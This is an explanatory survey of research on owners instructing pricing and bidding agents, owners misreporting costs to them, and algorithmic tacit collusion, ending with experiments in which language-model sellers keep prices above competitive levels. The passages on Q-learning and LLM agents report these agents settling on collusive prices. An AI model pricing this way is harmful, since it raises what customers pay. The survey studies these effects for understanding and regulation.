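
Each owner earns more by understating cost, whatever the rival does. If both do it, each sells 12 and earns 72. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 10 above true cost to 6 above it. When owners can choose any number, they also understate cost by 6 in equilibrium.

The incentive to lie shrinks as the number of sellers grows, and a monopolist has no such incentive because it has no rivals to influence. An owner could also protect itself by ordering its agent to sell exactly 10, since rivals cannot influence an agent that never responds to them. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners will usually want more flexibility because demand and costs change after they give their instructions.

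### Why the lie reverses when sellers set prices

When sellers compete on price, owners tend to do better by making their agents less aggressive. Suppose each firm's sales equal 12 minus its own markup (price minus cost) plus 0.8 times its rival's markup. If both agents maximize true profit, each sets a markup of 10, sells 10 and earns its owner 100.

If Owner 1 alone tells its agent that cost is 4.2 higher than it is, the agent raises its markup to 12.5. This lets the rival's agent charge more too, and it raises its markup to 11. Owner 1 earns 103.75 and the rival earns 121. If both owners overstate cost by 4.2, both markups rise to 13.5 and each owner earns about 126.

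The reversal comes from how the rival responds. A firm's best response is usually to sell less when its rival sells more, but to raise its price when its rival raises its price. An owner wants its rival to sell less or charge more, so it picks the lie that has that effect in its kind of market. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also concluded that choosing managers' incentives strategically makes quantity competition more competitive and price competition more like collusion.

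### Learning agents don't need to know about the lie

Fershtman and Judd assumed that each manager knows what the rival's manager is paid to pursue. They defended this assumption by saying managers would work it out over time. Learning agents don't need to work out the rival's goals, because they adapt to what the rival does.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyse owners who each report some private facts to a regret-minimising agent and then leave it to play many rounds. On average, the agents' play approaches the equilibrium of the game as their owners described it, though neither agent has any information that an owner lied. In the paper's quantity-setting example, the owners earn 1/36 each if both tell the truth. If only one lies, and picks the best lie, that owner earns 1/32. If both lie, they earn 1/50 each. This is the game above in different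 units, and multiplying by 3,600 gives 100, 112.5 and 72. The best lie against a truthful rival understates cost by 7.5, so it earns slightly more than 112.

How owners fare when they lie to their agents about their goals depends on the game. In games similar to matching pennies, an owner can gain by lying if the other owner tells the truth, but if both lie as well as they can, they get the same payoffs as if both had told the truth. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, both owners end up better off than if they had told the truth.

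### Auctions where honesty stops paying

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders have to bid less than the item is worth to them and guess how much less. Textbooks therefore treat the second-price auction as the one that rewards honesty.

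Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found the opposite when owners report their values to learning agents. They simulated two agents that used multiplicative weights and could not bid above the values reported to them. One owner valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. In the second-price auction, the first agent soon learned to bid above 0.5. All bids above 0.5 won at the same price, so its bids spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The second agent then lost whatever it bid, so it had no reason to favour its full value and its bids stayed spread between 0 and 0.5. As a result, the winner paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

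That low price gives owners a reason to lie to their agents. Suppose an owner values the item at 0.4 and its rival values it at 0.5. If both are honest, the first owner's agent always loses in the long run. If the first owner tells its agent the value is 1, the agent wins almost every time and pays about 0.27, so the owner gains about 0.13 per auction and the item goes to the owner who values it less.

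In the first-price auction, the lie hurts the owner. Both agents learn to bid about 0.5, and the one with the higher reported value bids just enough more to win. An owner with a true value of 0.4 who reported 1 would win, pay about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 each time.

Textbooks rank second-price auctions above first-price auctions for encouraging honesty, but the ranking reverses when an agent bids for the owner. In a first-price auction, the agent needs the owner's true value to work out how far below it to bid. In a second-price auction, bidding the true value is optimal, but an agent that always loses does no worse by bidding lower. Learning therefore doesn't push the losing agent towards bidding its true value. Because the highest losing bid sets the price, the price stays low enough that an owner can gain by giving its agent a false value.

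The first-price proof assumes that the long-run pattern of bids settles down and that the agents use "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Multiplicative weights is one such algorithm. The second-price result depends on how the agents start, because agents that first bid at random for long enough do learn to bid their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller to lose less revenue when there are many advertisers whose values vary.

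Owners can also gain by misreporting their values under first-price rules. Kolumbus and Nisan studied an auction of two advertising slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks. If two owners both value a click at 1, then in equilibrium one exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports about 0.54. The seller gets 11% of the total value, down from 31% when both are honest, and the owners keep the rest. Each owner would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but if both do it, both lose money.

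Second-price auctions have a further weakness if agents can pay one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that the owner who values the item most can have its agent pay the others so that they learn to bid zero.

### Planning around a rival's learner

An owner can also replace its learning agent with a fixed plan designed to exploit the rival's. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much such a plan can earn, compared with the Stackelberg value, which is what a player would earn by publicly committing to a strategy before the other player responds. In the quantity example, a firm that committed to selling 15 would earn 112.5, because its rival would then sell 7.5.

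Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a planner can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. In some games where the learner has at least three actions, the planner can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against a mean-based learner. Here is such a game, with the planner's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
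| **Up** | 0, 1 | −2, −10 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −10 | −2, 10 | 2, 0 |

The planner would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Down is Middle. The Stackelberg value is 0. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a strategy in which the planner plays Up for 50 rounds and then Down for 50. The learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. That is Left for the first 50 rounds, after which the totals are 50 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Middle. When the planner switches to Down, Left's total falls to zero within five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle would be the better response, but its total takes all 50 rounds to climb back to zero. The planner earns 2 in each of the last 45 rounds, or 90 in total.

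The learner ends with 0. No single action would have earned more over the 100 rounds, so it has no regret. But if it had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have earned 450 more. Swap regret measures how much an agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, allowing a different replacement for each action. Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a planner can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero.

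*Mean-based algorithms* (2026) argues that such learners are "predictable" but not necessarily exploitable, because they need not suffer regret and may even benefit from the planner's commitment. That may be true in some games, but in this one having no regret did little to help the learner.

### Committing to a fast pricing rule

A simpler way to influence a rival is to install software that reacts to its prices. In an example from Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, two retailers would each charge $15 if neither used an algorithm. One then adopts a rule that immediately undercuts the other by $3. The retailer without the algorithm knows that cutting its price won't win customers from its rival, because the software will cut the rival's price too, so it might as well charge more. Its price could rise to $20, and its rival's to $17.

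The effect can be large. In the markup example above, suppose one firm's software instantly matches the other's markup. The other firm then does best by raising its markup from 10 to 30, the level the two would choose as a joint monopoly.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm with a fast pricing algorithm that it rarely changes. Its rival maximises only current profit, which rules out ordinary collusion. If the first firm can commit to a rule but is no faster than its rival, prices rise but most of the extra profit goes to the rival, as in the example where one owner overstated its cost. If the first firm is also faster, it can earn more than its share of the profit the two would make by colluding, and consumers can end up worse off than under collusion.

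The rival doesn't have to know that the algorithm exists. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that sees only its own prices and profits and adjusts its price in whichever direction seems to raise profit. Whenever this rival lowers its price, the algorithm quickly does the same, so the rival gains few customers. It concludes that its customers don't care much about price, so it charges more.

Some evidence supports the model's assumption that retailers differ in speed. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some large online retailers updated prices once a week while others did so several times an hour. The faster retailers also had lower prices. This fits the undercutting story, but the same pattern would appear if the most efficient retailers had both lower costs and better software.

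### Can owners predict what their choices will earn?

All of these strategies require the owner to know roughly what each choice will earn. The agent design game assumes the owner knows this, since the payoff table is given. An owner that misjudges the payoffs can do worse than if it had told the truth. In the markup example, an owner that copied the trick from the quantity game and *understated* its cost by 4.2 would earn 87.75 instead of 100.

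How well a language model does as an agent depends heavily on its opponent. *Artificial Social Intelligence*, by Tennenholtz and Madmon, describes tests by Shapira and colleagues in which language models bargained, negotiated and tried to persuade one another. No model was best against every opponent. The paper also reports an experiment with agents that revise documents to make them rank higher in search results. An agent built on the language model Llama scored 0.640 for promoting its document when Llama also did the ranking, but less than 0.1 when the ranker relied on matching words. A word-matching agent scored about 0.43 with those simpler rankers and 0.049 with Llama. An owner therefore needs to know what its agent will face, and that can change whenever another party updates its model. Affonso found large shifts in cooperation between model generations, which suggests that an old payoff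 table could badly mislead an owner.

Changing an agent's instructions may also have less effect than the owner expects. In Project Deal, a trial market run by Anthropic, telling agents to bargain aggressively made little difference.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) considers an owner who lies to offset a bias that the provider built into the agent. Suppose a shopping agent avoids a certain kind of product more than its owner would like. The owner can compensate by exaggerating how much it wants that kind of product. This works if the owner knows which options the agent will find. If the owner doesn't know, the exaggeration can lead the agent to choose something worse than it would have chosen if the owner had told the truth.

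Planning around a rival's learner requires even more knowledge. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that a player cannot learn through repeated play how to steer a no-regret learner towards the Stackelberg outcome unless further assumptions hold, for instance about the learner's algorithm. A firm might be able to make such assumptions if its rival bought a well-known pricing tool, but it would probably be guessing if the rival's agent were unfamiliar.

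Owners who can't predict payoffs might still find profitable lies by trial and error. An advertiser could report several values to its bidding agent and keep the one that earned the most. Kolumbus and Nisan measured the gain from each lie over 50,000 simulated auctions. A large advertiser may take part in that many auctions quickly, but a house buyer never will. If rivals are experimenting too, what each owner learns goes out of date when the others change their reports, which is the same problem their agents face. The platform that runs the auctions sees every bidder's results and often supplies the bidding agents, so it may know better than the owners which lies would pay.

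## Do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without agreeing to?

An owner can push prices up by overstating its agent's costs, or by installing software that instantly matches a rival's price cuts. Prices can also rise when every owner honestly tells its agent to maximise profit and the agents cannot communicate. Economists call this tacit collusion. Learning algorithms have produced something like it in many simulations since 2020, but researchers still disagree about why prices stay high and how often this happens in real markets.

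### The standard test market

Most of these simulations use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes as the standard benchmark. Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment in every period. Each customer buys from one of them or from neither. Seller *i*'s share of the customers is

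*q*ᵢ = e^((*a*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)/μ) / [ Σ e^((*a*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)/μ) + e^(*a*₀/μ) ]

where *p* is a price, *a* is a product's quality, *a*₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and the sum runs over all sellers. The parameter μ measures how different the products seem to customers. When μ is close to zero, the cheapest seller takes almost everyone. When it is larger, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Economists call this logit demand. The seller's profit is π*ᵢ* = (*p*ᵢ − *c*) *q*ᵢ, where *c* is the cost of one unit.

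The usual settings are *a* = 2 for both products, *a*₀ = 0, *c* = 1 and μ = 0.25. With 1,000 potential customers and prices in dollars, they give these two benchmarks:

| | Price | Customers per seller | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot Nash equilibrium | $1.473 | 471 | $223 |
| Joint monopoly | $1.925 | 365 | $337 |

The monopoly price is what one firm would charge if it owned both sellers. The collusion index places the sellers' average profit π̄ between the two benchmarks:

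Δ = (π̄ − π^N) / (π^M − π^N)

If the sellers average $320 each, the index is (320 − 223)/(337 − 223) = 0.85.

### How repetition can keep prices high

When two sellers both charge $1.925, either can earn more by cutting its price alone. If one cuts to $1.66 and the other doesn't, the first earns $412 and the second $201. If they competed only once, both would cut to the Nash price.

When two sellers compete every day, each can respond tomorrow to what the other does today. Suppose each follows the rule "charge $1.925 until the other seller cuts its price, then charge $1.473 forever". A seller that cuts its price gains $75 once, then loses $114 every day afterward. With a discount factor of γ, those later losses are worth 114 × γ/(1 − γ) today, which exceeds $75 whenever γ is above about 0.4. At the usual setting of 0.95, they are worth $2,166, far more than the $75 gain. The same kind of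 threat can sustain cooperation in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Most economists count high prices as collusion only if they are supported by a scheme that rewards sellers for keeping prices up and punishes them for cutting. Sellers might also charge too much because they haven't noticed that they would earn more by charging less. Calvano and colleagues argue that owners would soon replace software that made this mistake, so regulators would have little reason to worry about it.

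### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning agent, the kind that keeps a table of profit estimates and updates one after each action. The agents could choose among 15 prices, from a little below the Nash price to a little above the monopoly price. They remembered only the two prices charged in the previous period, so each agent had 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates.

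The agents priced at random at first, then less often over time. In period *t*, each agent picked a random price with probability e^(−β*t*) and otherwise picked the price with the highest estimate. In the setting the paper examines most closely, β was 0.000004, so an agent priced at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and less than 2% of the time after a million. A session ended once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. With mid-range settings, sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average.

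Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and ran 1,000 sessions for most of their analyses. The average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination, and 0.85 in the setting they examined most closely. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate or given them any information about the market beyond the prices and their own profits.

The researchers then checked whether the agents still kept prices high when threats couldn't work. An agent without memory can't respond to a rival's price cut, and an agent that ignores the future isn't deterred by a response. The index was low when the agents had no memory. It was 0.16 when the discount factor was reduced to 0.35, and up to 0.12 of that could be because the Nash price wasn't one of the 15 available prices. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) found a similar pattern, with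 the index rising from 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.65 at 0.95.

The most influential test was a forced price cut. After training, the researchers overrode one agent for a single period and made it charge the price that would earn the most in that period. Both agents then returned to their learned rules. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and prices gradually returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 however large the forced cut was. The forced cut lowered the first agent's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

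If the forced price cut was small, both agents then charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues point out that this would be odd if prices were just returning to a stable level, but makes sense as a punishment for the cut.

High prices also survived changes to the market. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. By contrast, groups of four people almost never colluded in early laboratory experiments, though some later experiments found that they sometimes do. High prices may survive with more sellers partly because a larger group has more to gain from colluding. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), going from two sellers to four lowers the Nash price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Collusion weakened most when a seller entered and left the market at random, which brought the index below 0.60 and made price cuts profitable in a good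 share of cases.

In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), Q-learning agents took turns setting prices as sellers. They reached collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices available, they increasingly ended up in asymmetric price cycles, but average prices were still above the competitive level.

### Are the agents just bad at exploring?

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices in simulations where threats could not have been the cause. The agents sold identical products, which cost them 1 each, to customers who would pay up to 2. The agents either had no memory or cared only about the current period, so the sensible price was barely above cost, but they settled on much higher prices.

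These agents updated only the estimate for the price they had just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also tested agents that worked out what every other price would have earned and updated all their estimates at once. When such agents cared only about current profit, prices fell to the competitive level. Working out what other prices would have earned requires some knowledge of demand, which not every seller has.

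*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how updating one estimate at a time can keep prices high. For example, suppose two agents without memory are both cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma from earlier.

1. Each agent's estimate for cooperating is close to 4. Now and then an agent tries defecting and gets 6, so its estimate for defecting climbs.
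2. When that estimate passes the one for cooperating, the agent switches. The other agent now gets 0 for cooperating, and it soon switches too.
3. Both agents now get 1, so their estimates for defecting fall. They rarely try cooperating, so those estimates barely change and still mostly reflect the time when the other agent was cooperating.
4. Once defecting looks worse than that old estimate, both agents return to cooperating at nearly the same time, and the cycle starts again.

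Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The agents cooperate most of the time, though neither can remember what the other did and so neither can punish it. The effect disappears if the agents update the estimates for all actions at the same speed. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), memoryless agents also colluded less when their price changes were less synchronised, and their profits were close to competitive when the changes were least synchronised.

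Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, came to a similar conclusion about algorithms that operate batteries. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which they attribute to poor exploration rather than excessive sophistication. If that is right, better software might bring prices down. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, ran simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the ones that seemed to be colluding.

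Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), which compares two ways of exploring prices in the market that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had used. In the first, which Asker and colleagues had chosen, every estimate of what a price will earn starts far too high. An agent tries a price, earns less than expected, lowers that estimate and moves on to another price, until its estimates match what it earns. The second is the random exploration used in the 2020 experiment. Memoryless agents that explored in the first way ended up with high prices, while memoryless agents that explored at random almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. But agents that explored at random earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when they had a memory and cared enough about the future.

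Calvano and colleagues therefore distinguish "genuine" collusion from "spurious" collusion, in which agents overlook chances to earn more. They accept that spurious collusion exists, and say that Banchio and Mantegazza's cycles occur only when exploration is limited. The same random exploration led to competitive prices whenever threats were impossible, which is good evidence against the claim that poor exploration explains all the apparent collusion. It doesn't prove that the agents with memory used it to make threats.

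### Is the punishment real?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the 2020 market and got much the same prices. On average, prices settled about 67% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. If both sellers charge that price, the profit-based index is about 0.87. As usual, the rival responded to the forced cut by lowering its own price, and prices then recovered. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

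They then stopped the agents from learning and tried other disturbances. When they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival reacted as it had to a cut, dropping its price from about 1.78 to 1.51, and then prices recovered. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same resting point, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Even untrained agents with random tables returned to their earlier prices after 70% of forced changes, although they took longer.

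The trained agents also did badly against a rival that actually punished undercutting. This rival kept its price high until the agent undercut it, then charged the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77% of agents had undercut it and permanently lost the high prices. The agents' tables could have held a better strategy, because the researchers wrote working punishment rules by hand in the same format.

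Finally, they calculated the most profitable pricing plan against each agent's fixed rule. On average, it earned 17.5% more than the agents' own pricing. So a seller would have lost money from the single price cut that researchers usually test, but could have gained from a better-planned series of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices last because the agents have stopped experimenting and never discover that series.

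The reaction to price rises is the weakest part of this case because, as both sides in the dispute acknowledge, a rule that punishes any departure from the usual price would also respond to a rise. The 17.5% gain is harder to dismiss, but finding the best plan requires complete knowledge of the rival's rule, which no seller in a real market would have. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the gain was smaller, at 10.4%.

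Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, with agents missing only 0.2% of possible profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found just one pair in which both agents were playing a best response, which appears to conflict with the 2020 results. They think the earlier calculation let an agent depart from its usual rule once and then return to it, while theirs lets the agent keep departing.

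The claim that these agents learn to set high prices looks solid, but the claim that they learn to deter each other looks weaker than it did in 2020. Customers pay the same whether or not the agents deter each other, but a regulator that searches pricing software for threats could find none in a market where prices are well above the competitive level.

### Would it work outside a simulation?

*Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* points out that 850,000 periods would take more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the fastest rate Amazon allowed. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning can learn to collude, but only so slowly that it wouldn't matter to a firm. They add that the simulated sellers all start at the same moment and use the same algorithm, settings and price options, even though the first alternative pricing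 rule the three researchers tried did better. To them, this much coordination suggests that the owners would need an explicit agreement.

That last step seems too strong, because two shops might well buy identical software from the same provider. But the point about alternatives is serious, because in an agent design game an owner has no reason to keep an algorithm that earns less than another it could install.

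The slow learning may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because profits in the 2020 simulations began to rise long before training was complete. Firms can also train an agent in a simulated market before they let it set real prices, and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) treats this as the realistic way to use Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes a more advanced class of algorithms that learned collusive pricing much sooner than Q-learning, though only in some runs.

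However, an agent that has learned to collude with one partner colludes much less when first paired with another. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained agents new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but not to its old level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off, and prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. A shop that trains its agent against a copy of that agent therefore probably won't get high prices when it first competes with an unfamiliar one. Real rivals also update and replace their software, which would keep disrupting whatever the agents had learned together.

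Collusion can lower prices in markets where agents decide more than the price. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), the sellers' agents set prices and bid for advertising space. Colluding sellers bid less for the space, which lowers their costs. Under some conditions, customers paid less than they would have if the sellers had competed.

### High prices with no threats and no mistakes

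*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise without either threats or a failure to optimise. The dispute so far assumes that one of the two is needed.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Customers will pay up to $1, and the cheaper seller gets all of them. If the sellers set prices only once, the Nash equilibrium price is close to zero. Now suppose they set prices repeatedly, and one seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as any single fixed price would have. The other seller draws a random price between $0 and $1 every round, regardless of what the learner does.

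If the learner charges *p*, the other seller's price is higher with probability 1 − *p*, so the learner earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is greatest at 50 cents. The learner ends up charging about 50 cents nearly all the time and earns 25 cents per round. The other seller wins the other half of the rounds at an average price of 25 cents and earns 12.5 cents per round. Customers pay 37.5 cents on average, while competition would have brought the price close to zero.

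The second seller can do better with a different random pattern. Suppose the chance that it charges at least *p* is 0.37/*p*, for every price from 37 cents to $1. The learner then earns 37 cents per round with any price in that range, because a higher price loses exactly enough sales to cancel the gain. A tiny adjustment to the pattern makes the top of the range slightly more profitable for the learner, so it charges almost $1 and sells in 37% of rounds. The second seller sells in the other 63% at an average of 58 cents and also earns about 37 cents per round. Customers now pay about 74 cents on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues got the same figures when they computed the best fixed pattern numerically.

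Their theorem is broader. If one seller uses any no-regret algorithm, and the other uses any strategy that earns at least as much as random pricing would, then both sellers earn a fixed share of monopoly revenue, however small the steps between allowed prices are. The guaranteed share is tiny, but the numerical results suggest that actual prices can be high.

Neither seller undercuts the other. The learner wouldn't gain by it, since no price does better against the second seller's pattern. The second seller could win almost every round for a while by charging slightly less than the learner, but the learner would adjust its prices. If the learner also has no swap regret, then in the long run no plan earns the second seller more than the best fixed pattern. Each algorithm is therefore a best response to the other, so neither owner is making a mistake. The second seller also can't be threatening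 anyone, because it never reacts to anything.

This is a problem for the usual definition of collusion, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments. The learner adjusts its price only to follow its own profit, and it would respond to a drop in demand in the same way. Its adjustments could still be seen as a threat, because the second seller knows that steady undercutting would drag prices down, but a rule against them would forbid sellers from responding to the market. US law has long relied on banning secret deals between competitors, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains. There is no sign of such a deal in this case.

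Neither algorithm looks collusive by itself, either. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices in this market fall to the competitive level when both sellers use ordinary no-regret algorithms such as multiplicative weights. Other economists have proposed that regulators measure swap regret, because prices must become competitive if neither seller has any. The second seller in the example would fail that test. Because the learner was charging almost $1, the second seller could have earned nearly $1 per round, instead of 37 cents, with a fixed price just below the learner's. The second seller's owner could fairly reply that this calculation assumes the learner would never have adjusted its price.

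### Petrol stations, Amazon and simulated traders

Automated pricing was common well before these experiments. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. The software's effect on competition is much harder to determine, because firms rarely disclose how it works and prices can be high for many other reasons.

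The best-known field study is of German petrol stations, by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024). German stations have to report their price changes to a public authority, so the data are unusually detailed. No public record shows which stations use pricing software, so Assad and colleagues looked for abrupt changes around 2017, when the software became widely available, in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to its rivals.

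According to Lee's summary, where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. If the software only helped stations to judge demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained as well. The increase was also slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* says collusion in this market took a couple of years to develop, about as long as other researchers found for petrol stations where people set the prices.

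The method could mistake a change in a station's pricing habits for new software when the cause was something else, such as a new policy at its parent brand. Stations may also adopt software when they already expect margins to improve. Assad and colleagues tried to address this by using brand-wide adoption decisions, which depend less on conditions at any one station. Even if software did cause the increase, the data can't show how, and Calvano and colleagues note that this is usually true of field studies of this kind. The agents might have learned to punish price cuts, started moving their prices together by accident, or followed rules somebody wrote for quickly matching rivals' prices.

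Pricing rules are easier to see on Amazon, where Leon Musolff (2022) had data from a company that sells repricing software, so he knew which sellers used it. Many of them had chosen simple rules that undercut the cheapest rival by a small amount, which drives prices down. Others used rules that returned to a high price at regular times, often at night. A rival whose software is set to price just below the cheapest seller then raises its price too. The pattern is consistent with tacit collusion, but the sellers chose these rules themselves, so it is little evidence of what learning agents would discover on their own.

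In financial markets, the main evidence still comes from simulations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers find automated financial traders will collude with each other* reports on a working paper by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji that attributes collusion to a mix of "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". The simulated traders have private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on it, the price soon reflects what they know and their profits vanish, so they earn more as a group by trading less heavily.

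In calm markets, the agents learned to hold back until a price movement suggested that somebody was trading too much, and then to trade heavily for a while. This resembles the punishment explanation. In noisy markets, they couldn't tell a rival's trades from chance, but they still held back, because after a few unlucky losses they stopped trying heavy trading and never learned that it would have been profitable. The two sides of the argument about pricing algorithms could both be right, each about a different kind of market. Trading firms keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders don't know whether real trading agents behave in either way. But a trading agent can go through a million rounds in days or even hours, so the objection that learning takes too long is much weaker for trading than for shops.

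## Do agents built on different language models still keep prices high together?

A Q-learning agent needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices high, but a language model doesn't need this training because the text it was trained on already includes a great deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran what seems to be the first experiment on whether language-model agents also keep prices high.

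Two copies of GPT-4 acted as sellers in the standard test market, where the Nash price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.93. Each run lasted 300 periods, and in each period every agent received its goal, its unit cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of market history and its own notes from the previous period. Nobody told the agents how demand worked or that their rival was also software. They could communicate only through their prices.

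In the last 50 periods, prices were well above the Nash price, but how far above depended on the wording of the instructions. Fish and colleagues wrote two versions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". With the first version, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some prices went above the monopoly price. With the second, prices averaged $1.69 and the collusion index was about 0.55. The second version gave the model no new information, since agents given either version said in 20 out of 20 trials that undercutting usually sells more. An owner could easily write either sentence without thinking about collusion.

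### Do the agents fear a price war?

The agents' notes suggest that prices stayed high partly because the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned price wars, 221 were about avoiding them, and about 60% of those came from agents with the first instructions. But a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early period of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set that period's price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by about 4 cents on average. Substituting a plan to undercut the rival lowered the price by about 4 cents.

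So the notes affect prices. But the monopoly price is 45 cents above the Nash price, so one sentence expressing worry accounts for only a small part of the increase, unless its effect builds up over many periods.

The agents' punishments also look mild. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, agents with the first instructions charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and agents with the second charged about 0.2 cents less. Even if the rival kept its price 10 cents lower forever, the first estimate implies that the agent would eventually lower its own by only 2 cents, which would hardly deter anyone. These estimates come from ordinary price movements, and the agents might respond more strongly to a large cut. As with Q-learning, there is better evidence that the agents keep prices high than that they do it by threatening to punish price cuts.

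### Why a mixed market might compete harder

Fish and colleagues mostly paired identical agents, but real sellers buy software from different providers. To keep prices high without communicating, sellers must arrive at similar prices and guess how the others would respond to a price cut. Copies of one agent should do both more easily, so many researchers expected that mixing different agents would lower prices.

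Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give two more specific reasons, both of which make threats less effective: one seller may ignore the future, or may be unable to see its rival's prices. They tested both ideas with sellers built on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters:

| Pair of sellers | Price above the Nash price |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
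| One patient, one that ignores the future | 10% |
| One that sees the rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 7% |
| One language model, one trained Q-learning agent | 2% to 8%, never settled |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |

The last pair took more than twice as long to settle as two copies of the large model but ended at nearly the same price. The difference in ability was apparently not enough to make the sellers compete.

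A smaller test with GPT-5-mini makes collusion look less fragile. The mixed pairs still charged less than two patient agents did, but their prices were 36% and 42% above the Nash price, higher than even the monopoly price. Two patient agents charged $2.31, which was far too high for their owners' good. With 1,000 potential customers, each would earn about $239 at that price, only $16 more than at the Nash price, because so many customers would buy nothing.

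Keppo and colleagues also report that prices fell to 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% above it with five. However, they compare all these prices with the Nash price for two sellers. With four sellers, the Nash price is $1.33, so the observed price of $1.63 was about 23% above it. With five, the Nash price is about $1.31, and even the lowest-priced seller ended about 16% above it. Adding sellers made it harder for prices to settle, but prices moved much less towards the competitive level than reported.

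### Four models from four providers

None of these markets mixed language models from different companies. Lee tested such mixes in September 2026 in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each model used the lowest reasoning setting its provider allowed. The instructions, shortened from Fish and colleagues' first version, told each agent to maximise long-run profit. Agents saw the last 20 periods and their own short notes, and could not talk to each other. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

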